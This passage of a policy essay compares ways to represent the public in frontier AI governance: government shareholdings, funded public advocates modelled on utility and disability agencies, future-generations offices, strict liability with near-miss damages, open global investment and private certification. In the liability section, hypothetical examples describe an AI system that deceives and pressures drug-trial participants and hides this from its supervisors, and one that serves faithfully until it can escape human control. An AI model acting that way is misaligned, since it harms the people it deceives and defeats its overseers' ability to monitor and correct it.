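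Nvidia's recent history supports the same point. CBS News reports that the White House was instrumental in getting Jensen Huang reinstated as chief executive in November 2026, when the government owned none of the company. Mint reports that a rule published in January 2026 also requires Nvidia to pay the government part of the proceeds from some AI chip sales to China, so the government already earns money from exports it can forbid. A stake would deepen this conflict of interest because, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) notes, Washington sets the export controls that affect Nvidia's overseas sales.

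Mukunda adds that foreigners would see a partly state-owned developer as an arm of the US government. He mentions that in June 2026 France's domestic intelligence service moved to replace the American software company Palantir, days after Washington cut foreign users off from Anthropic's most advanced models. But the US government cut off access by regulation, without owning shares. The example shows that foreign users already have reason to distrust American control of AI, but it is weaker evidence of how much public ownership would increase that distrust.

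### What the safeguards cost

The Sanders bill tries to separate the owner from the regulator by giving the votes to a commission. Its members could not own AI shares and would keep their jobs if share prices fell. Voters would lose some democratic control, because they could not remove the commission if they disliked its decisions. Congress would still have the conflict that Mukunda describes, because senators would write the laws on AI while their constituents received payments that depended on the companies' success. Some would object to any rule that reduced those payments.

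Non-voting stock would stop officials from using the boardroom for political purposes, but it would not remove the government's conflict of interest. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that a government with shares is a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". Even without votes, the government would gain when the company's profits rose, so it would still have a financial reason to regulate lightly. Giving up the votes would also take away the public's influence over dangerous decisions.

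If the government holds a golden share or appoints a public director but has no claim on profits, it has no investment to protect, though it may still favour the industry for the sake of jobs or military power. Displaced workers and other members of the public also receive no money under this arrangement, but a legislature could raise money for them through a separate tax.

A government could instead spread its investment across many companies. OpenAI's own proposal of April 2026, summarised by Thubron, was for a fund that could buy shares in AI developers and in the many firms that use AI. Norway built its fund from petroleum revenues, as the Hoover Institution points out, and invests in thousands of companies. A government with holdings like these has little reason to protect any one developer, but it also owns too little of each to influence what they build.

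The Sanders bill also includes a safeguard against collusion. An owner of half of every large AI company could make them stop competing, so the bill forbids the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate rivals' conduct. The American Action Forum doubts that this would work, because the commission's directors would pursue the same goals at every company. It also fears that companies would use those directors to lobby for rules that keep new competitors out.

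For catastrophic risk, coordination might be the main advantage of owning half of everything. In the earlier example of five developers, one careful board reduced the combined yearly risk only from about 4.9 to 3.9 percent. A commission that made all five adopt the same safeguard, and halved each one's risk from 1 to 0.5 percent, would reduce it to

1 − 0.995⁵ ≈ 2.5%.

If the safeguard delayed every company by three months, a developer that wanted to go ahead could argue that the commission was coordinating its competitors, and the bill has no exception for safety.

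## The view that a separate public advocate is needed

A public advocate is a publicly funded office that represents a group of people before the officials who make the decisions. It neither regulates a company nor owns any of it. In an article for New York University's *Annual Survey of American Law*, Stein uses the term "proxy advocate" for a body that appears before an agency on consumers' behalf and can put evidence into the agency's record. A fully equipped advocate could also read the documents the regulator reads and ask a court to overturn the regulator's decision.

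Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to let a developer release a model. A public director would take part in the company's decision and would owe duties to the company. An attorney general might sue after the release, if the office had time alongside its work on fraud, drugs and consumer complaints. A separate advocate would work only on representing the public, and would do so before the release. The advocate could not block the release, so it would depend on a regulator or judge who could.

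### Why a regulator might need watching

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, start from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players can each cooperate or defect. A company defects by evading the law, and a regulator defects by punishing the company whenever it can. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If they expect to meet again, cooperating can be better for each of them, because either can retaliate next time. When they cooperate, the company admits faults early and the regulator gives it time to fix them.

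The same conditions make corrupt deals easier. An official who visits one company every month can gradually learn whether it returns favours. A study of 96 Australian agencies, co-written by Braithwaite, found that agencies were less inclined to prosecute if they regulated few companies or a single industry, if the same inspectors repeatedly visited the same companies, and if many inspectors came from the industry. A regulator of frontier AI would probably have all of these features. Healthy cooperation and regulatory capture would explain the study's finding equally well.

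Agencies usually guard against capture by rotating their staff and limiting their discretion, which also makes useful cooperation harder. Rotation would be especially costly in AI, where few officials understand the models. Ayres and Braithwaite prefer what they call tripartism, which gives a public interest group three rights:

- to see all the information that the regulator has;
- to sit at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate;
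- to sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

An invented example shows how this could prevent a corrupt deal. An official can overlook a failed safety test in return for a later job worth $2 million. Exposure would cost the official $10 million in lost earnings and reputation. If nobody else reads the test results and the chance of exposure is 5 percent, the expected cost is

5% × $10 million = $0.5 million,

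so the deal pays. If an advocate receives the same results and the chance rises to 50 percent, the expected cost is $5 million and the deal no longer pays. The advocate does not have to win a hearing to have this effect.

A company could try to buy the advocate too. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is competition: if many groups can get the information and want the role, a rival can expose one that has sold out. With two independent readers, each with a 50 percent chance of exposing the deal, the combined chance is

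1 − 0.5² = 75%.

A single government office faces no such rival. Ayres and Braithwaite were thinking mainly of citizens' groups, such as unions whose elected safety representatives accompany factory inspectors. But they accept that legal rights are of little use to a group that cannot afford experts, and they want the state to pay for some. Several US states already pay private groups to take part in utility cases. EDF's *How Intervenor Compensation Strengthens Utility Decision-Making* concludes that new participants need outreach and support as well as money. An AI advocate could share its documents with a few funded groups if those groups could keep the documents secure.

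Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case for tripartism as purely theoretical. The article *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that they do not take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough, and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. The record of existing advocates is a better guide than either argument.

### Consumer advocates in electricity cases

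Most American electricity companies have had a local monopoly, so state commissions decide what they may charge. Thirty-three states have created publicly funded consumer advocates since the early 1970s, mostly when prices were rising steeply and people feared that the companies had captured the commissions.

A typical case starts when a company asks to raise its prices. The advocate receives the company's filing and evidence, hires an accountant or economist, and challenges the figures at a hearing. The commission then decides which investments customers must pay for, what return shareholders may earn, and how to divide the costs between households and businesses. It must base its decision on the evidence and explain why it prefers one position to another. If it ignores the advocate's evidence, the advocate can appeal to a state court.

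In 2006 the electricity company Commonwealth Edison wanted an extra $337 million a year from customers in Illinois, including an 11 percent return for its shareholders. The Citizens Utility Board, an advocate the state legislature had created, hired an expert who calculated the return by a different method and argued that it should be much lower. The commission did not adopt his figure, but it allowed 10.045 percent, less than the 10.19 percent its own staff had recommended.

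One case is weak evidence, because the commission might have cut the return anyway. In *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy in the electric utility sector*, Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013) examined all 1,349 major reviews of US electricity prices between 1980 and 2007. They controlled for lasting differences between states, so their estimates depended largely on what changed when a state created an advocate. They also adjusted for the possibility that companies wait to ask for an increase until they expect a good result.

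With an advocate present, commissions allowed shareholders a return about 0.45 percentage points lower. An average company had $1.75 billion of shareholders' money invested, so it lost

$1.75 billion × 0.45% ≈ $7.9 million

a year, or 3.7 percent of its operating income. A typical advocate's office cost between $1 million and $2 million a year. If the company passed the whole saving on evenly, a household would save only $6.12 a year. This is the kind of small loss that private lawsuits leave alone.

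Household prices also fell relative to what shops and factories paid. This saved each household about $42 a year, nearly seven times the saving that came from shareholders. Fremeth and colleagues advise caution about this estimate, because only three states created an advocate during the years this part of the data covers. If the figure is roughly right, the advocates mostly moved costs from voters to other customers.

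States that create advocates may also have commissions that already favour consumers. To account for this, the researchers predicted which states would have an advocate from whether they had a general state ombudsman. These ombudsmen handle complaints about government but take no part in electricity cases. The estimated effect on returns rose to 0.83 points. The method works only if ombudsmen have no other connection to low returns. That is doubtful, because the researchers chose ombudsmen partly as a sign of pro-consumer feeling, which could also influence a commission directly. The smaller estimate seems safer, though it too does not measure what the advocates did in each case.

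Advocates also negotiate settlements. *Stipulations, the consumer advocate and utility regulation in Florida* (Littlechild, 2006) found that the state's Office of Public Counsel settled more than 30 percent of reviews of utilities' earnings between 1976 and 2002. These settlements produced more than three quarters of the price cuts from such reviews. Littlechild also found that the average cut was seven times larger with a settlement than without one, though the office may have concentrated on the companies with the most to give back.

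Another analysis of Florida cases, *A study of the negotiated-settlement practice in regulation*, estimates that both the advocate and the company care more about the immediate price change than about what customers will pay later. An advocate who likewise put immediate effects ahead of later ones would represent people not yet born poorly.

The other parties can also settle without the advocate. In 2025 Florida Power & Light agreed a price increase with groups representing industrial users and retailers, while the Office of Public Counsel and consumer groups offered a rival proposal. The company called the rival proposal "illusory and unenforceable", according to the public radio station WUWF (2025). The commission's chairman ruled that nobody could settle the case without the company, and that the rival proposal "functions essentially as a position paper", according to WGCU (2025), another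 station. The Office and the consumer groups could still use its arguments against the company's settlement.

*Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2022) estimates that even after decades of advocacy, commissions still allow utilities significantly higher returns than several benchmarks suggest. The advocates' measured effect is fairly small and concerns money, which is easy to count. Nobody has comparable evidence on whether an advocate reduces the risk of a rare disaster.

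### Disability agencies that can demand records

American protection and advocacy agencies, which represent people with disabilities, can start investigations themselves, whereas consumer advocates mostly wait for a company to ask for something. In 1975, Congress required states to set up these agencies, three years after a television report exposed squalor and neglect at Willowbrook, a New York institution for people with intellectual disabilities. A state must have one to receive certain federal disability money, and it can be a nonprofit or an independent state body. Under the main statute, the governor may appoint no more than a third of the agency's board.

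The agencies can enter public and private facilities and investigate suspected abuse. They can read a resident's records, usually with consent. If a resident has died or is in immediate danger, the facility must hand over the records within 24 hours, even without anyone's consent. The agencies must keep the records confidential.

In 2006 the Virginia Office for Protection and Advocacy investigated two deaths and an injury at state-run mental hospitals. Officials refused to release the hospitals' internal reviews of what had gone wrong, saying state law protected them. The office, itself part of Virginia's government, sued the officials in federal court. An appeals court stopped the case, ruling that a state agency could not use a federal court against its own state.

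In *Virginia Office for Protection and Advocacy v. Stewart* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled six to two that a state agency can sue officials of its own state in federal court to stop a continuing breach of federal law. Private people can already bring such suits, and the majority saw no reason to treat a state agency differently. It helped that Virginia had given the office its own lawyers and the power to sue without the attorney general's permission. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that a federal court should not decide a dispute between two parts of one state's government.

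An AI developer could make the same argument for secrecy that Virginia did. Hospitals say that doctors will be less frank in reviewing a death if outsiders may read the review, and engineers might be less frank about a failed safety test. The disability statutes allow disclosure despite this real loss of frankness because an institution has an obvious interest in hiding its mistakes.

A right to records would also help an AI advocate establish standing. Unlike the claimants in *Clapper*, an advocate refused test results it had legally requested would already have lost something, and it would be asking the court only for the documents. The right would not let it sue over the underlying danger. Federal appeals courts have disagreed even about how far disability agencies can sue on behalf of the people they represent.

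Disability agencies can find problems by visiting known institutions and hearing complaints from clients. A dangerous AI model may harm no one until it harms a great many people, so an AI advocate would need to look for other signs of danger.

### Why offices for future generations have struggled

People not yet born cannot complain, so a few countries have appointed someone to do it for them. *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024) describes Hungary's Commissioner for Future Generations as one of the strongest such offices yet created. Parliament established it in 2008 and elected the commissioner, who had to be a lawyer with expertise in environmental or conservation law. Recent party politicians could not apply.

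The Hungarian commissioner investigated citizens' complaints about threats to their constitutional right to a healthy environment, and could call for a damaging activity to stop, with police backing. The office handled more than 200 substantive cases a year, many successfully. These cases used much of its resources, and its work covered only the environment.

The office lost most of its powers and much of its budget when a newly elected government wrote a new constitution and merged Hungary's four parliamentary commissioners into one. Jones and colleagues think its interventions against government and business had probably created pressure to weaken it. They also suspect too few people knew about the office to defend it. But the government merged all four offices at once, so these interventions may have mattered less than Jones and colleagues suggest.

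Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. Its head could comment on bills, delay them by asking for time to study them, and initiate bills of his own. The commission's work ended after the first five-year term because parliament, apparently to save money, did not appoint a new head.

The Welsh office has lasted longer with weaker powers. *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, by Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo, describes Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, which requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. A commissioner advises these bodies and reviews what they do. They must take reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to, but the commissioner cannot block a decision. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, campaigned against a motorway around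 Newport that was to cost well over £1 billion. The Welsh government cancelled it in 2019 because of the cost and the damage to protected wetlands. Her campaign probably helped, though others had opposed the road for years.

Finland's Committee for the Future has the longest record, dating from 1993, and almost no formal power. It consists of 17 members of parliament from all parties, and the government tends to adopt its responses to official reports on the future. Jones and colleagues think it has survived partly because it is too weak to provoke a serious challenge.

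Four offices are too few to show that strong powers shorten an office's life, and utility advocates are evidence against that claim. They can take regulators to court, yet Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had abolished one. A likely reason is that electricity customers vote and receive a bill every month, so a politician who abolished their advocate could expect complaints. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006) found that states created these offices more often where fuel costs had risen sharply and Democrats governed with insecure majorities. A party that expects to lose power has a reason to create an office that will keep defending its voters. Future generations cannot vote, so they cannot reward a party that creates an office for them.

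### What exists for AI

The European Union's AI Act divides parts of an advocate's job among several bodies.

| Body | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts | Information that the European Commission requests from developers for it | Alert the Commission's AI Office to a risk from a general-purpose model |
| National bodies that protect fundamental rights | Documents on AI systems in listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | Ask for a technical test of such a system |
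| Organisations that a member state has approved to sue for consumers | Evidence that a court orders a company to disclose | Seek an injunction or compensation |

The scientific panel comes closest to dealing with catastrophic risk. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and must give reasons. The AI Office may then demand documents or evaluate the model, and the Commission can ultimately make the developer restrict or withdraw the model. But the AI Office does not have to act on an alert, and the Act gives the panel no way to appeal. The Commission also chooses the experts, whose job is to advise it, while an advocate would sometimes have to argue against the Commission.

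Unlike the panel, approved organisations can sue. Under a 2020 directive that now covers the AI Act, they can ask a court to stop a breach that harms or may harm consumers, without showing that anyone has lost money. This avoids the problem that defeated the claimants in *Clapper*. But the directive protects only consumers, so it leaves out displaced workers and most people abroad. An organisation must also know about a breach before it can sue, and the directive gives it no routine access to tests of unreleased models.

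Ireland shows how easily such powers can lack funding. The Ombudsman for Children, which investigates complaints about how public bodies treat children, is one of the rights bodies with new access to documents. Its *OCO Submission Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks for explicit provision of extra resources so that these bodies can use their new powers effectively. The Oireachtas's *Bill Digest Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) describes a bill under which Ireland's AI office will enforce much of the Act there. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI office should be independent* (2025) reports that the office sat inside the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment in October 2025, and that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties wanted it to be independent, with its own commissioner and budget. A regulator inside a department responsible for attracting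 business is a good example of one that an outsider should watch.

Elsewhere, proposals are closer to complaints offices than to advocates. The New York City Council's *Introduction 919* (2026) would create an AI office inside the city's consumer protection department. The office would receive complaints and recommend enforcement, but the department's head would appoint its director. In Canada, Badri Narayanan proposes an AI ombudsperson to investigate complaints, such as those from people wrongly denied a benefit by an AI system. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, argue more generally that AI regulation concentrates on preventing harm and must also offer redress. Such offices could help many people with small losses but are less suited to a danger that has not yet produced a complaint.

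Yusuf and colleagues connect AI with future generations and recommend an international network to study possible futures. Such a network could advise governments but not challenge them.

In February 1978 the US House of Representatives voted 227 to 189 against a broader version of this idea, a federal office that would have represented consumers before other agencies and in court. President Carter supported it, but the Business Roundtable and other business groups lobbied hard against it. An AI advocate would probably face similar opposition from some of the most valuable companies in the world.

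### Giving the advocate a decision to challenge

No federal agency in the United States has to approve a frontier model before its release, so an advocate modelled on the state offices that represent utility consumers would have no hearing to take part in. NARUC, the association of state utility regulators, explains that states designed consumer advocates for the formal cases of the 1970s and 1980s, and that regulation is now changing. Advocates have partly adapted, and Katz and Schneider (2023) report that they consider working groups, public meetings, legislative hearings and even press conferences essential to their work. But officials can ignore what an advocate tells them at a meeting, while a commission has to respond to the evidence presented at its hearings.

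A legislature could create occasions for the advocate to act by statute. The EU AI Act already requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Developers could send the advocate a similar notice, and another when a test finds that a model has a listed capability, such as giving substantial help with making a pathogen. Like a disability agency, the advocate should also be able to open an investigation on reasonable suspicion, for instance after a warning from an employee.

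An AI developer should not control whether its model is reviewed. Fremeth and colleagues found that electricity companies were 14 percentage points less likely to undergo a price review in a given year in states with an advocate, probably because many put off asking for an increase. Customers usually benefit from that delay. But if an AI developer could avoid a review by keeping a model for internal use, the public would still face the risk, and nobody outside the company would have examined the model.

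Once notified, the advocate would need the full test results, the records of incidents and enough access to the model to run its own tests. Some of that material could help an attacker, so its staff would need security checks, and leaks would have to be a crime. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The public cannot see these summaries, but as a modest first step, the legislature could let an advocate read them.

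The advocate would also need a right of appeal. The regulator should have to answer the advocate's evidence in writing, because an office that regulators may ignore has much less influence. Fremeth and colleagues make this point about Britain, which has well-funded consumer bodies but requires less detailed reasons from its regulators. American courts rarely review an agency's decision not to act, so the statute would also have to allow appeals against inaction. In a state with no AI regulator, the advocate could instead ask a judge for a short halt if the developer had broken its own published safety plan. A state court could hear that case without applying Article III.

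Money is the easiest of these powers to take away. Some utility advocates depend on the state budget, while a fee on customers' bills pays for others, according to NCEP's *Consumer Advocates Mini Guide* (2022). Their size varies enormously. A table in *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario’s Energy Sector* lists 86 staff and $16.2 million for California's office, against 6 staff and $991,200 for Delaware's. An AI advocate would compete for staff with the developers themselves. With invented figures, a levy of 0.05 percent on $100 billion of industry revenue would raise

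$100 billion × 0.05% = $50 million,

enough for 100 specialists at $500,000 each, including equipment and overheads.

A levy written into the statute would protect the advocate from an annual budget fight, although a determined legislature could still repeal it, as Hungary's did with its commissioner's powers. The Israeli problem is simpler to solve, by keeping the outgoing advocate in office until a successor arrives. Independence also means control over cases and staff. AARP, the American organisation for older people, says in its policy statement *Consumer Advocate Offices* that an advocate must decide its own policy, manage its own cases, and hire and dismiss its own staff.

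### Whose side the advocate takes

Electricity customers nearly always want lower bills, but members of the public disagree about AI, so an advocate who claimed to know what "the public" wanted would be guessing.

Utility advocates face a milder version of this problem. Most represent every class of customer, yet they seem to favour households, who vote, over businesses. Similarly, an AI advocate would probably come to focus on harms that current voters notice.

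A narrow mandate would reduce the guesswork. The statute could tell the advocate to argue for the physical safety of people outside the transaction, including foreigners and future generations. The developer, which has every reason to argue well for the benefits of release, would present that side, and the regulator would weigh the two arguments. The advocate wouldn't have to judge whether release was good overall, just as a defence lawyer doesn't have to know whether a conviction would be good for society.

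Displaced workers might need a different advocate from the one who represents the public on safety. NCEP notes that seven states have more than one utility advocate, and a legislature could appoint separate AI advocates for safety and for workers. Two advocates would cost more and might contradict each other, but the regulator would hear about conflicts that a single office might settle in private. Ayres and Braithwaite go further and do not define the public interest in advance. For each law, they would choose the group best able to contest the interest that law protects, even if the group has interests of its own.

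Choosing the advocate and writing the mandate would still be political. But a bad choice would do less damage than it would with a regulator or a public shareholder, because the advocate could only argue and appeal.

### What a delay would cost

A proceeding usually takes longer with another participant, because there is more evidence and argument to hear. Florida Power & Light filed its request in February 2025 and proposed its settlement in late August, before the hearings. An AI developer might release two new models in that time.

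Whether a delay is worthwhile depends mainly on how dangerous the model is. Suppose a 30-day review costs the developer and its customers $10 million a day, or $300 million in total. For the project in the earlier example, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion in harm, the expected loss was $10 billion. The review would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by

$300 million ÷ $10 billion = 3%.

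If the worst outcome were $500 billion in harm, the expected loss would be $0.5 billion, and a review would have to reduce the risk by 60 percent to be worthwhile, which would be difficult for any review. Reviewing most models would be a waste of time. The threshold for review should therefore be high enough that the advocate examines perhaps a few models a year.

A deadline for objections would also help. The advocate might have 30 days to object, after which the developer could release the model unless the regulator or a judge ordered it to wait. An appeal would not automatically suspend the release, since otherwise a weak objection could delay a useful model for a year. But a judge would sometimes have to decide within days whether a danger justified a halt, using evidence that the developer and the advocate interpreted differently.

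## The view that liability, wide ownership and outside auditors are enough

An attorney general, a public director and a publicly funded advocate all cost money, and any of them could serve the wrong interests. Some writers would instead protect outsiders by making developers pay for the risks they create, letting people everywhere buy shares in the developers, or having private auditors check their work. Others think political control of AI does more harm than good. Few of these writers discuss public representatives directly, and nearly all leave the government some role. But if any of their proposals worked well, a representative would have much less to add.

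### Charging developers for near misses

Economists usually deal with an externality by making whoever causes it pay. Weil (2024), a law professor, applies this to frontier AI in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He would make liability the main way of governing it, with regulation to fill the gaps.

Weil's first proposed change is strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes however careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to prove carelessness, which courts define narrowly. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that when a driver hits somebody, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. A developer that ran all the standard tests before releasing a model would therefore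 probably owe its victims nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards could fail.

Strict liability alone does not solve the problem of a company that is worth less than the damage it could do. Weil would make such a company pay for a possible catastrophe in advance, through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation.

He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants fall ill and lose $100,000 each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. But the jury also finds that using such an untrustworthy system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss was

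$1 trillion × 0.2% = $2 billion,

so the participants would also receive $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million each.

That award covers the whole risk only if every deployment of this kind ends in a lawsuit. If one in ten does, there will be 50 lawsuits for every catastrophe (10 percent divided by 0.2 percent), and each award will have to be

$1 trillion ÷ 50 = $20 billion.

The rarer the near misses, which Weil calls warning shots, the larger each award must be, until the company cannot pay that either. Weil writes that punitive damages can cover a disaster 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss if there are 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe, but only ten times as large if there are ten. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* suggests that insurers could feasibly cover all or most of a $20 billion loss. On that figure, damages from ten warning shots would cover a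 catastrophe of $200 billion, a fifth of the one in the example.

Weil sees no strong reason to expect warning shots to be rare. But he describes a system that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control, and nobody could sue over such a system before then. If warning shots turned out to be rare, he would consider requiring developers to get approval before release, as drug companies must.

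### Objections to near-miss damages

A developer might respond by preventing the small accidents without reducing the large risk. A filter that stopped the system from lying to patients would end the lawsuits but do nothing about a system that was waiting for a better opportunity. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a LessWrong forum discussion, a supporter of the proposal accepts this and wants the damages formula to give heavy weight to how closely the small harm and the large risk are correlated. That seems right, but it gives juries another difficult quantity to estimate.

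Jurors would have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen. If they settled on 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, and it is hard to see what evidence would decide between the two. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and before the system has failed in a way that reveals its risks. This is a good answer to people who prefer regulation, though a regulator's specialists would have the experience of assessing many models, which most jurors would lack.

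American law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims could seldom prove in an AI case. The US Supreme Court also wrote in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards much above nine times the compensation would satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process. In the drug trial the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of recklessness, and he prefers legislation because developers would then know the rule in advance. But a statute cannot override the Constitution, and *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* lists due process among its reasons for doubting the proposal.

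That paper favors having the government insure developers against the catastrophes that no private insurer will cover, and charge each developer according to its risk. Developers would pay premiums whether or not an accident had happened, so premiums would give a steadier signal than occasional verdicts. But an official would have to set the premiums, and that official would face the same industry pressure as any other regulator.

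Trout would keep strict liability but cap it, so that insurers could afford to provide cover. He notes that a company's assets limit what it can pay anyway. Weil rejects caps, which the United States has used for nuclear power since 1957. He thinks they make sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, whereas he mainly wants it to make developers afraid of the largest disasters.

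Near-miss damages would also give the drug trial's participants control of a claim that mostly concerns other people. They lost $10 million, and the other $2 billion reflects the danger to everyone else. If the developer offered each participant $5 million to settle in secret, many would accept, since that is 50 times their loss and an appeal might leave them with much less. The developer would then pay $500 million for a $2 billion risk, and the public would not learn what went wrong. An attorney general or advocate with a right to object to such settlements could reduce this problem.

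Weil himself would use other tools for some harms, such as AI-assisted election interference, which nobody could sue over. He also favours prizes and subsidies for safety research, because developers would underinvest in it even if they expected to pay for accidents. He thinks liability works badly on governments, because they are generally immune from lawsuits and their officials care more about politics than money. His supporters therefore have a reason to oppose government ownership, which might weaken the only incentive they rely on.

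### The bills so far

Legislators have considered strict liability but not near-miss damages. In 2025 the Rhode Island General Assembly had two bills before it, both endorsed by Weil, to make developers liable for harm to people who do not use their systems. A Senate committee held one of them for further study that March, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358*.

Four representatives introduced a successor in February 2026, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). The bill would make a developer liable, however careful it had been, when its AI system did something that would be negligent, criminal or an intentional wrong if a person did it. The developer would owe nothing if the user had intended the conduct or caused it by negligence, or if the system had met the standard expected of a human in the same job. The participants in the drug trial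 could probably recover their $10 million, but the developer would pay nothing for the larger risk. If a criminal used a model to harm people, the victims could not recover anything from the developer under the bill.

Gilrein (2026), writing for the industry group TechNet, objected that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety. This is hard to accept, since a developer that has to pay for accidents saves money by preventing them. His objection to the bill's scope is stronger, because the bill treats anyone who trains or fine-tunes an AI system as a developer, which would include a student who adapts a small free model.

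The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, covers only developers that have trained a model with more than about 10²⁶ operations. It makes them strictly liable for any of the following:

- 100 or more deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to property;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

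Developers could not use contract terms to avoid these claims, and the bill makes no exception for criminal misuse. But the drug trial, in which 100 people fell ill, is below every threshold, so the developer would owe nothing under the bill for Weil's near miss. After a real catastrophe, victims could still collect no more than the company and its insurers had. Although the bill is built around liability, it also relies partly on a public official, because it lets the attorney general seek an injunction and penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit where infrastructure is involved.

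### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) would encourage people and governments all over the world to buy shares in the companies that develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. He would also make it as hard as possible for any government to seize these companies. This resembles the present arrangement, which he considers an advantage because property rights are better established than any institution invented for AGI. He does not claim much confidence in the model and offers it mainly for comparison with others.

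Bostrom compares it with a project owned by the US government, which would exclude everyone outside the United States, about 95.8 percent of the world's people and 74 percent of the world economy. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything.

| Distribution | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| A US government project in which all Americans have equal stakes | About 0.96 |
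| Ownership of stocks worldwide | Perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 |
| Ownership of all wealth worldwide | About 0.89 |

The first figure is easy to check. If one group has equal stakes and everyone else also has equal (possibly zero) stakes, the coefficient is the favoured group's share of the total minus its share of the population:

1 − 0.042 = 0.958.

Open shareholding therefore looks slightly less unequal, and Bostrom thinks the gap would widen because governments in many countries would tax the profits. But the figure for stocks is his estimate, and the figure for the US project assumes that foreigners get nothing whatsoever. If the project gave a tenth of its benefits to foreigners in equal parts, the coefficient would be

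0.9 − 0.042 ≈ 0.86,

and the US project would be the less unequal of the two. A government might not be so generous, but the comparison depends on that political choice more than on who owns the company.

The coefficient is also a poor measure of control. A person with 1 percent of the shares gets 1 percent of the dividends, but has no control if somebody else has most of the votes. Bostrom's illustration includes shares with one vote and founders' shares with 1,000 votes. If a company issued a million of the first kind and 10,000 of the second, the founders would own about 1 percent of the shares and have

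10 million ÷ 11 million ≈ 91 percent

of the votes. He would ideally distribute both profits and votes widely. Anthropic now sells shares to the public, but its founders keep 50.1 percent of the general vote.

People who own nothing cannot buy shares at all. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence each, but argues that they would have even less under most realistic alternatives. He adds that governments, charities, religious organisations and sovereign wealth funds could buy shares for them and decide democratically how to vote. Suppose such a fund wanted a tenth of Anthropic for the poorest four billion people. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, this would cost

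$96.5 billion ÷ 4 billion ≈ $24 each.

Twenty-four dollars is a lot for some of these people and little for a rich donor, but either way the founders could outvote the fund. A fund that votes shares for people who cannot act for themselves is a public representative. Bostrom's answer therefore still needs public representatives, though it gives the job to many institutions around the world, which might be better than giving it to one government.

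Bostrom's argument about excluding foreigners applies mainly to government ownership. Foreign investors would keep their shares under a public advocate or a golden share, and an advocate's mandate could cover foreigners who own none. Bostrom also keeps a large role for the host government, which could ban an unsafe product or halt development until the company met safety standards. Foreign shareholders would have no vote on those decisions. He suggests that other governments could sue a public benefit corporation that neglected its mission, though under Delaware law they would first have to own enough shares.

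Near-miss damages fit badly with this model, because Bostrom wants governments to promise foreign investors that they will not confiscate the company or its profits. Those investors might see little difference between a special $20 billion tax and a $20 billion award by an American jury for a disaster that never happened.

### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough to AI. He proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers who choose to take part. Certified developers would have to meet a higher standard of care than the law now requires, which might include making their models harder to trick, monitoring them for illicit requests and giving them to the government for testing before release.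 In return, the law would protect these developers from tort suits (claims for civil wrongs such as negligence) over their customers' misuse of the models.

Suppose a gang uses a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital and its patients can sue the gang, but it is probably abroad, unidentified or out of money. The developer may be the only party able to pay. They have a weak claim against the developer today, and they would have none if it were certified. Certification's legal protection would also rule out near-miss damages in such cases, so the developer would not have to pay for the much larger attack that the same weakness could have allowed.

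One could reply that the victims give up very little. Suppose, for illustration, that they now recover 5 percent of their losses on average, so they bear $95 million of every $100 million in damage. If certification prevented 5 percent of the damage, they would bear the same $95 million even without compensation. A stricter standard of care could well prevent more, which would leave the victims better off as a group. But the people hit by the remaining attacks would get nothing from the developer. The calculation also leaves out whatever care developers take today because they fear being sued.

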